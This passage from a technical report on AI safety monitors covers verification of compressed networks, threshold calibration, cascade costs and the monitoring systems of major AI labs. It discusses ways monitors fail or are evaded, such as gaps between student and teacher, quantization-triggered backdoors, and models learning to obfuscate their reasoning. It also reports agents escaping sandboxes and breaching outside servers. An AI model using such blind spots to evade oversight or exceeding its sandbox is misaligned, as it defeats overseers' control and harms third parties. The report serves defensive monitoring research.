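On average, the repair network corrected 32.7% of the flips and created new ones on 4.2% of the other images. When the researchers ran DFLARE again on six of the repaired networks, it still found a flip from every starting image, but it needed 1.5 to 4.5 times as many tries. The researchers couldn't get a reasonable result from repair in speech recognition.

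Testing on equal numbers of flips and ordinary images also makes the repair look better than it would in use. One 8-bit ResNet-20 disagreed with its original on 62 of 10,000 test images. Its repair network corrected 15% of the flips DFLARE found and created new flips on 0.52% of other images. At those rates, it would correct about 9 of the 62 flips and create about 52 new ones. Naturally occurring flips may be easier or harder to repair than DFLARE's, but a developer should check any repair on ordinary traffic before using it.

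### Proving a limit on the difference

However long a search runs, it can't prove that no flips remain. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, describe the trade-off: testing works on large networks but proves nothing, while verification gives proofs but needs small networks or approximations. Differential verification tries to prove that the outputs of an original network f and its compressed version f′ differ by less than a chosen amount ε on a whole region X of inputs:

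|f′(x) − f(x)| < ε for every x in X

The simplest approach is to bound each network's output separately and subtract. An example with one neuron shows why this works badly. The neuron uses ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves others unchanged. Its weight is 0.52, which quantization rounds to 0.50, and its input x can be anything from −1 to 2.

- *Bounding each version separately.* ReLU(0.52x) lies between 0 and 1.04, and ReLU(0.50x) lies between 0 and 1.00. These ranges don't record that both neurons receive the same x, so the analysis has to allow for one output being 1.04 while the other is 0. The limit on the gap is 1.04.
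- *Bounding the difference directly.* If x is negative, both outputs are 0. If x is positive, they differ by 0.02x, which is at most 0.04.

The direct limit is 26 times tighter, and its advantage grows as errors pass through more layers. In *ReluDiff*, Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020) tested whether two existing tools could prove that a network gives the same output as an exact copy of itself. One tool had no result after several hours, and the other could not complete the proof however long it ran. ReluDiff took less than a second.

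ReluDiff pairs each neuron with its counterpart in the other network and bounds their difference layer by layer. If the final bound is below ε, the proof is complete. Otherwise the program tries sample inputs to find a counterexample, and if that fails, it splits the region into smaller parts and starts again. It may also run out of time without an answer. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 test properties, and none of the other tools proved more than 413. *NeuroDiff* (2020) reduces the error further with tighter approximations.

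A limit on how much compression changes a model's outputs guarantees the same label only when the original model's logits are far enough apart. Suppose a proof shows that compressing a guard model changes its "safe" and "unsafe" logits by at most 0.04 each. The gap between them can then change by at most 0.08, so the label can't flip if the original model's gap was larger than that. For smaller gaps, the proof doesn't rule out a flip.

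*Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) shows that this weakness is fundamental. Reasoning about differences doesn't generally help to prove that two networks give the same top label throughout a region. The paper also proves that the problem is coNP-complete, so no known method solves every case quickly. Its tool, VeryDiff, can instead check that the networks agree wherever the original is confident enough, and it certified 327% more such cases than a leading general-purpose verifier. Such a proof would suit a quantized monitor well because it would rule out the confident flips described above while still allowing the networks to disagree on near ties.

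### Why language models remain out of range

These proofs cover small networks. ReluDiff's tests included networks that recognise digits or physical activities, as well as the ACAS Xu networks, which advise aircraft on avoiding collisions and have six hidden layers of 50 neurons each. The distilled guard from Lee and colleagues is small by current standards but has 435 million parameters.

Computing time is one obstacle. Whenever a neuron's input could be positive or negative, the verifier has to either approximate the neuron's output or examine both cases, and n such neurons can produce up to 2ⁿ combinations. ReluDiff and VeryDiff handle feed-forward networks with ReLU, but language models also contain attention layers, which multiply activations by one another. Both tools compare the two networks layer by layer. A quantized copy has the same layers as its original, but a distilled student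 often has fewer layers than its teacher.

Choosing the region X for prompts would remain a problem even with faster computers. For images, X can be every picture whose pixels differ from those of a given picture by at most a small amount. But a prompt is a sequence of discrete tokens, and nobody has a mathematical description of all harmful prompts. A proof about small changes to the vectors that represent a prompt would cover many vectors that correspond to no text and omit most rewordings of the same request.

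### Setting the threshold with a statistical guarantee

Conformal risk control gives a weaker guarantee than a proof, but it works with a model of any size. It chooses a monitor's alarm threshold from labelled cases so that the expected error rate stays below a limit. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applied it to monitors that read an answer as the model writes it. After each step, a separate model gives a safety score, and the monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold.

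To limit false alarms, the developer runs the monitor on n harmless cases and counts as a failure each case that triggers an alarm. The developer then chooses the highest threshold for which:

(failures + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ limit

With 999 cases and a 5% limit, at most 49 may fail, because (49 + 1) / (999 + 1) is exactly 5%. With 1,000 cases the maximum is still 49, although 50 would be 5% of them. The calculation counts the next case as a failure to guard against a sample that happens to contain unusually few failures. Because of this added failure, no threshold can meet a 5% limit with fewer than 19 cases, even if none of them fails.

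The same rule can limit how often the monitor misses harm. The developer then uses only unsafe cases, counts those that trigger no alarm, and chooses the lowest threshold that meets the limit. With 999 unsafe cases, the monitor may miss at most 49.

The guarantee holds on average over the calibration sets the developer might have drawn, so any one set can still produce a threshold with a higher error rate. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that holds with a chosen level of confidence. At 95% confidence, a simple binomial calculation gives a limit of about 38 failures in 999 instead of 49.

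In the experiments, the basic rule kept average false alarms within the chosen limits, but the monitor's detection rate depended on the model that supplied the scores. A 1.5-billion-parameter classifier trained for the task caught nearly all harmful answers in one dataset. Llama Guard's detection rate stayed below 80% on conversations in which people had tried to provoke harmful replies. The summary *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models* gives detection rates of about 99.5% for the classifier and 32% for Llama Guard at a false alarm limit of 20%.

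A limit on false alarms does not guarantee any level of recall. A monitor that scored answers at random could meet a 5% limit by flagging 5% of all answers, but it would catch only about 5% of the harmful ones.

Schirmer and colleagues also tried to detect wrong solutions to mathematics problems from the probabilities that Mistral-7B already computes for its own words. With false alarms limited to about 30%, this method detected around half of the wrong solutions, while a separate 7-billion-parameter model trained to check mathematical reasoning detected more than 90%. Khan and T's 6-bit copy, by contrast, detected errors only about as well as the original model's own uncertainty. Training a monitor for the task seems to add information that compressing the original model doesn't.

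The labels used to calibrate a student classifier, like those used to test it, have to be independent of the teacher. Otherwise, the calibration rule limits only how often the student disagrees with the teacher.

### When the guarantee lapses

The rule assumes that the calibration cases and the next case are exchangeable, as if they had been shuffled together. When the next harmless case is ranked by score with the 999 calibration cases, it is therefore equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places, at most 50 of which lead to an alarm.

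New kinds of traffic break this assumption. Suppose a developer calibrates a monitor on English alone, and it flags 5% of harmless English conversations and 15% of harmless conversations in other languages. If other languages grow to 40% of traffic, the false alarm rate rises to 9% even though the monitor is unchanged. A change in the base rate alone affects the monitor's precision but not its false alarm or miss rate, because the rule counts false alarms only among harmless cases and misses only among unsafe ones.

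Updating the monitored model can also make a monitor out of date. A student classifier that reads replies will receive text with different wording and different kinds of mistakes. A probe will read activations that no longer have the meaning it learned. A disagreement alarm will compare the new model with a copy of the old one, so the update alone will cause some of its alarms. A classifier that reads only prompts is affected least, though users may send different requests to a more capable model.

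### Re-testing after an update

To re-test, the developer first remakes any copy of the monitored model, then collects current prompts with the new model's replies and has them labelled independently. The developer chooses a threshold on one part of this sample and tests it, unchanged, on the other. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) proposes a protocol of this kind for probes that monitor AI agents. The protocol locks the threshold at a stated confidence level, audits it without further adjustment, and limits the developer's claims to what that one evaluation supports.

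The test has to use the exact software and hardware that will run the monitor. *One Checkpoint, Four Converters* (2026) studies how the choice of conversion program changes a model's individual answers, and tests a set of inputs meant to catch such changes. It also describes how Shin (2026) ran one 8-bit model on seven classes of hardware. Accuracy held up, but two classes gave identical decisions only if they used the same routine for integer arithmetic. A monitor moved to a different chip may therefore need a new test even if its weights stay the same. For a new quantized copy, Kaya's comparison with the original and an 8-bit null would show whether a shift exceeds ordinary noise.

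Labeled harmful exchanges are the hardest data to obtain. A 5% limit on misses requires at least 19 of them. If 1 exchange in 1,000 is harmful, a developer has to label about 19,000 random exchanges to expect to find 19 harmful ones, and about a million to find 999. Hiring people to attack the model produces harmful cases much faster, but the guarantee then applies only to attacks like theirs. Randomly sampling unflagged traffic, which some operators already need to do for other reasons, can show whether real users' harmful requests differ from those attacks.

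### How gaps can be exploited

A user who wants harmful output can look for requests on which the student is weaker than its teacher. In a cascade, requests that the student lets through never reach the larger classifier, so the whole system misses any harmful request that the student misses. Statistical calibration doesn't prevent this, because requests chosen in response to the monitor's behaviour don't come from the calibration distribution.

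Retraining on known failures has had mixed results as a defence. Lee and colleagues' student learned to recognise one kind of encoded request from 25 examples, which suggests that a small monitor can catch up quickly once its developer knows about a weakness. In the repair experiment on image networks, the search still found new flips, though it took longer. Together, these results favour treating retraining as continuing maintenance.

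Quantization can also be exploited. Egashira and colleagues (2024, 2025), whose work Kaya cites, showed that someone can construct a model that behaves well at full precision and badly once quantized. Testing only the original would miss this, so a developer who downloads a model and compresses it into a monitor should test the compressed version. Kaya's paired comparison includes that test, but Kaya measured it on ordinary models. It would catch a deliberately constructed one only if the test prompts happened to trigger the bad behaviour.

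Training a model against its monitor can also teach the model to evade it. If developers penalise the model whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model can avoid the penalty by behaving better or by misbehaving in ways the monitor doesn't recognise, and training rewards both equally. A weaker student gives the model more ways to misbehave undetected, and the model can learn them without anyone intending it to. Baker and colleagues (2025) examined this risk in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*.

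Developers can keep one monitor out of training and use it to check the result. Lee and colleagues' prompt-generator experiment included such a check, although it tested for false alarms, not missed harmful text. Llama-Guard-3 exposed the false alarms of the two older classifiers but agreed closely with its own student. That agreement could mean the student was hard to exploit, or that it shared its teacher's weaknesses, so a held-out monitor is a better check if it doesn't come from the same teacher.

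## Small monitors in deployed systems

AI companies have published more about how they arrange their monitors than about how they made them. In the systems they describe most fully, the layer that uses the least compute is a probe on the monitored model's own activations, not a distilled or quantized student. Other layers may contain students, but the companies mostly haven't disclosed where the models in those layers came from.

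### OpenAI's four layers

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors its own agents during training, testing and internal work. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists four layers, numbered from 0, and then a human response. The news reports NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* and Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) explain what each layer does:

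- *Layer 0* is a set of probes that look for worrying patterns in the agent's activations. OpenAI tuned them to catch as many cases as possible, at the cost of more false alarms.
- *Layer 1* is a language model that reads the agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and tool use. It looks for deception, unauthorised actions and attempts to manipulate a test.
- *Layer 2* is an investigating agent that reconstructs the events and can run code in an isolated environment. One version looks for security incidents and another for behaviour worth studying.
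- *Layer 3* compares the transcript with network logs and other outside records before deciding whether to alert a person. OpenAI uses it for sensitive workloads.

Each layer examines fewer cases than the one before and uses more compute on each. The last layer also adds a new source of evidence, which matters because Zanolini's payment monitors wrongly approved the same payments only when they read the same source.

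OpenAI sends two workloads straight to layer 1, where a full model reviews them without the probes first selecting what to review. One is the reinforcement learning of its most advanced models, in which a model learns from rewards, and the other is internal use of its coding agent, Codex. NDTV Profit attributes this to the probes' sensitivity but doesn't explain further.

For other traffic, OpenAI also sends layer 1 a random 5% of what the probes don't flag. According to Diario TI, OpenAI does this because it is still assessing whether the probes can detect unknown forms of misalignment. A probe learns from examples, so a new kind of misbehaviour may not produce the patterns the probe learned.

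OpenAI found that layer 1 monitors built on GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases than those built on two related models, Terra and Luna, partly because it had optimised the instructions for Sol. Diario TI notes that OpenAI's post gives no detection rates, so the size of the difference is unknown.

When a training example sets off these monitors, OpenAI keeps it in training and doesn't change the model's reward, which avoids rewarding the model for hiding its misbehaviour. But layer 1 depends on reading the agent's reasoning, and OpenAI believes that advanced models, including GPT-6 Astra, have gained more control over what their reasoning reveals.

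### A replay and a live alarm

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in an internal cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI hadn't switched on its misalignment monitors for the evaluation, but it later replayed the agents' recorded behaviour with the expanded monitoring system running. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the first escape, more than 30 hours before the point when the agents had breached Hugging Face.

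OpenAI ran the replay itself, and Diario TI notes that no independent validation has appeared. OpenAI had also expanded the system in response to this incident, so the replay tested it on a case its developers already knew. The result is good evidence that the system would catch a close repeat, but weaker evidence that it would catch an attack that unfolds differently.

Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a more informative live case from September, in which a model in training exploited a DNS misconfiguration (a fault in the service that looks up internet addresses) to reach the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. If this run skipped the probes, as advanced reinforcement learning runs do in the October description, then the more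 compute-intensive layers caught the model, and the case isn't evidence that a low-compute first layer works.

### The arithmetic of a cascade

A cascade saves money because the second monitor reads only what the first one passes on. Let c₁ and c₂ be the costs of the two monitors per item and e the share of items that the first passes on. Let r₁ be the first monitor's recall and r₂ the second's recall on the bad items that reach it. Then:

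cost per item = c₁ + e · c₂

recall = r₁ · r₂

Suppose the first monitor uses 1 unit of compute per item, the second uses 50, and the first passes 3% of items to the second. The cascade uses 1 + 0.03 · 50 = 2.5 units per item on average, a twentieth of the compute needed to run the second monitor on everything. If the first monitor's recall is 90% and the second's is 95%, the cascade catches 0.90 · 0.95 = 85.5% of bad items.

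A developer is more likely to know the second monitor's recall on all bad items than its recall on the ones that reach it. If the first monitor catches 90% of all bad items and the second catches 95%, the cascade's recall is between 85%, when they never miss the same item, and 90%, when the second misses only items the first has already missed. Shared misses therefore don't lower a cascade's recall any further, although they do defeat an alarm that relies on the monitors disagreeing. This is a reason to distil the first monitor from the second, because a student tends to miss items its teacher would have missed anyway.

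The table applies these numbers to a million items, of which 1,000 are bad. It assumes that the second monitor flags 1% of the harmless items it reads.

| | Second monitor reads everything | Cascade |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 50 million | 2.5 million |
| Bad items caught | 950 | 855 |
| False alarms | 9,990 | 291 |
| Precision | 9% | 75% |

The real gain in precision is probably smaller. Harmless items that the first monitor flags tend to resemble bad ones, so the second monitor will flag more than 1% of them. If it flags 10%, there are 2,910 false alarms and precision falls to 23%.

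False alarms limit how operators can use a monitor, even when compute is cheap. OpenAI acknowledges that false alarms prevent it from keeping alerts on around the clock for every workload.

### Sampling the traffic that raised no alarm

The first monitor in this example passes 97% of items as harmless. Sending a random 5% of those to the second monitor adds 0.05 · 0.97 · 50 = 2.4 units of compute per item, which nearly doubles the total to 4.9. The first monitor missed 10% of the bad items, so checking the sample raises the cascade's recall by 10% · 5% · 95%, or about half a percentage point, from 85.5% to about 86%.

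A random sample of the unflagged items is useful because it measures how much the first monitor misses. If the only aim were to catch more bad items, the money would be better spent on the most suspicious unflagged items.

Of the million items, about 970,000 raise no alarm, and 100 of those are bad. A 5% sample contains 48,500 items, about five of them bad. In about 97% of such samples, the second monitor will find between one and nine bad items. Correcting these counts for the sampling rate and the second monitor's own misses gives an estimate of between 21 and 189 items missed by the first monitor. The estimate of the first monitor's recall could therefore range from about 83% to 98%, when the true value is 90%. Pooling samples over a longer period would narrow the range, provided the traffic stayed similar.

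A sample with no misses still leaves room for some. If a fraction p of the unflagged items is bad, the chance of finding none in n samples is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the largest miss rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence:

p ≈ 3 / n

With 50,000 samples, this limit is 60 per million, which would allow about 58 missed items among the 970,000. If the first monitor has correctly flagged 900 bad items, its recall is at least 94%. If it has correctly flagged only nine, because the misbehaviour is much rarer, its recall could be as low as 13%. Reducing the limit to one per million would take about 3 million samples without a miss. At 50 each, those samples would cost 60 times as much as running the cascade on the original million items.

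These limits also hold only if the reviewer recognises every bad item in the sample. If it recognises only half, the limit of 60 per million doubles to 120 per million.

A teacher is poorly suited to checking its own distilled student, because it can find the cases that it flags and the student doesn't, but not the cases that both miss. The sample then measures only how closely the student matches the teacher, and a very faithful student appears to miss almost nothing, however poor its teacher is. People or a monitor with different evidence would have to check at least part of the sample. The monitors in OpenAI's arrangement are partly independent, because the probes use activations and the reviewer uses text.

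### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Anthropic described its internal monitoring in an August 2026 risk report, which Diario TI (2026) summarises in its comparison of the three companies' systems. An automated system uses models weaker than the ones they monitor to review transcripts of internal use after the fact. A separate monitor searches training data for signs that a model has gained rewards by cheating, and Anthropic reports that it doesn't train its models against that monitor.

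A weaker monitor could be an older model or a smaller one that the company trained separately, rather than a student. The summary doesn't identify this one as distilled or quantized.

Anthropic reviews some of its traffic only by sampling 0.2% of it, and incidents from its cybersecurity evaluations fell within that part. Suppose a kind of misbehaviour appears in k transcripts, and the reviewer always recognises it. The chance that a random sample includes at least one of them is:

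1 − (1 − sampling rate)ᵏ

When 0.2% of transcripts are sampled, the chance of sampling at least one example of a behaviour reaches 50% once it has appeared in about 350 transcripts, and 95% at about 1,500. At OpenAI's 5% rate, those numbers fall to 14 and 59. Sampling at a low rate can reveal a common behaviour but will usually miss a single serious incident.

Google DeepMind's plan for controlling its agents, published in June 2026, proposes judging monitoring by its coverage, ability to detect problems and response time. A prototype has reviewed about a million tasks by coding agents and became the basis for a live monitor of the company's agent Gemini Spark. According to the company, most flagged events reflected misunderstandings or overeagerness, not hostile intent. Such events can still be harmful, so the finding is better evidence of why agents misbehave than of how often the monitor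 raises false alarms.

The share of all bad items that a monitor catches depends on its coverage, the share of traffic it reads, multiplied by its catch rate on that traffic. Outside reviewers found coverage incomplete at both OpenAI and Anthropic. METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, tested OpenAI's system as it stood before the recent expansion. About 10% of the Codex traffic that OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed between May and July. With 90% coverage, a cascade that catches 85.5% of the bad items it reads would catch 77% of all bad items. OpenAI reports that it has fixed most of the faults the reviewers found. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that monitoring covered most internal and external settings, including every internal deployment with tools.

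### How developers made the cheap layers

Developers also use cascades to screen for harmful requests. The research digest *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of January 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have deployed cascades that begin with a probe. OpenAI's account of gpt-oss-safeguard, its reasoning model for classifying content, describes using smaller, faster classifiers to select what a larger reasoning model examines.

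The table lists the cheaper layers in these systems and whether each is a distilled or quantized student.

| System | Cheaper layer | Student? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, internal agents, layer 0 | Probes | No |
| OpenAI, internal agents, layer 1 | Language model reviewer | Undisclosed |
| OpenAI, content screening | Small classifiers | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, Claude traffic | Probe | No |
| Anthropic, internal transcripts | Weaker language models | Undisclosed |
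| Google DeepMind, harmful requests | Probe | No |
| Google DeepMind, coding agents | Prototype monitor | Undisclosed |

None of the entries is a confirmed student. Students may still be common, because companies often distill small models without saying so and usually treat numerical precision as an engineering detail. Meta distilled and quantized a guard model for phones, so at least one large developer considered a student suitable for practical use. But we can't apply the experimental results on students to the systems listed here without knowing what kind of models their monitors are.

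### Probes and students at equal cost

A linear probe multiplies each number in a vector of activations by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability:

score = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the activation vector, w holds the weights, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If h contains 10,000 numbers, the probe performs about 20,000 operations per token. A 2-billion-parameter student performs about 4 billion, or 200,000 times as many. The probe can therefore run on every token the monitored model generates. *Rogue AI agents is surface level monitoring enough*, a forum post, reports that OpenAI's probes do this.

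Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic found that linear probes roughly match a separate classifier 2% of the monitored model's size, which makes it possible to compare two cascades. Suppose the first monitor is a student 2% of the monitored model's size and the second is as large as the monitored model. If the student uses 1 unit of compute, the second monitor uses 50, as in the earlier example.

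| First monitor | Share passed on | Cost per item | Share of the monitored model's compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student, 2% of the model's size | 3% | 2.5 | 5% |
| Probe | 3% | 1.5 | 3% |
| Probe | 5% | 2.5 | 5% |

For the same money, the cascade that starts with a probe can escalate 5% of items, compared with 3% for the one that starts with a student. If the probe and the student are equally accurate, the probe will catch more bad items because its threshold is lower. The student is the better choice only if it catches more bad items in its top 3% than the probe does in its top 5%.

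The real difference in compute may be larger. Lee and colleagues' student took much more compute to run than its share of the teacher's parameters suggested, so a student with 2% of the teacher's parameters may need well over 2% of its compute. The January digest also describes probes as having production-ready resistance to jailbreaks while using orders of magnitude less compute than language model classifiers. Anthropic's figures are consistent with this. Placing its first classifiers unchanged behind a probe that added no compute and passed on 4% of exchanges would have cut their added compute from 23.7% to about 1%, which is what the newer system adds.

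These results may not apply to every student. The classifier in Anthropic's comparison screened for harmful content rather than an agent's misbehaviour, and it was not specifically a distilled one. A student that learned from a strong guard model might do better, and it might also use knowledge that the monitored model lacks, whereas a probe can use only what the monitored model already represents.

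Students can also be used in some settings where probes can't. A company that uses another company's model through an API normally receives only text, so only the provider can run a probe on the model's activations. A student can also screen a prompt before the large model processes any of it, and a student that reads only text may remain usable after an update changes the large model's activations. Students are therefore the first choice for nearly everyone except developers monitoring their own models, who would start with probes.

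### Misses that leave no record

An operator of a deployed monitor can measure its precision by checking its alarms. Recall is much harder to measure, because a missed case normally looks the same in the records as a harmless one. A monitor that catches 90 of 100 bad cases and one that catches 90 of 900 both produce 90 confirmed alarms. If the number of alarms doubles, the monitored model may be misbehaving more, the monitor may have become more sensitive, or people may be using the model more.

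OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) acknowledges several of these problems. Monitors may miss misbehaviour, and rare failures may take a long time to appear. Changes in users and tasks make it hard to compare one model with the next. When a safeguard blocks an action, researchers can't see what the model would have done without it. Internal traffic reflects the work of OpenAI's researchers, so results from it may not apply to customers.

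Developers can avoid part of the problem by testing monitors on known bad cases. OpenAI uses recorded incidents, simulated attacks and artificial transcripts for this. It also gives auditor agents large amounts of compute to search for situations where a model misbehaves, then tests whether its safeguards would catch the behaviour. These tests can measure recall directly, but only for failures that someone imagined, recorded or found. Random sampling is not limited to those failures, but it finds rare ones slowly and depends on the reviewer.

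OpenAI also runs a version of its internal monitoring system on customers' use of its most capable models. This version can pause a conversation and show the user why. Unlike the internal system, it doesn't routinely send flagged cases to OpenAI's staff. That protects customers' privacy, but it also gives OpenAI fewer confirmed cases, which makes it harder to learn how often the monitor is wrong.
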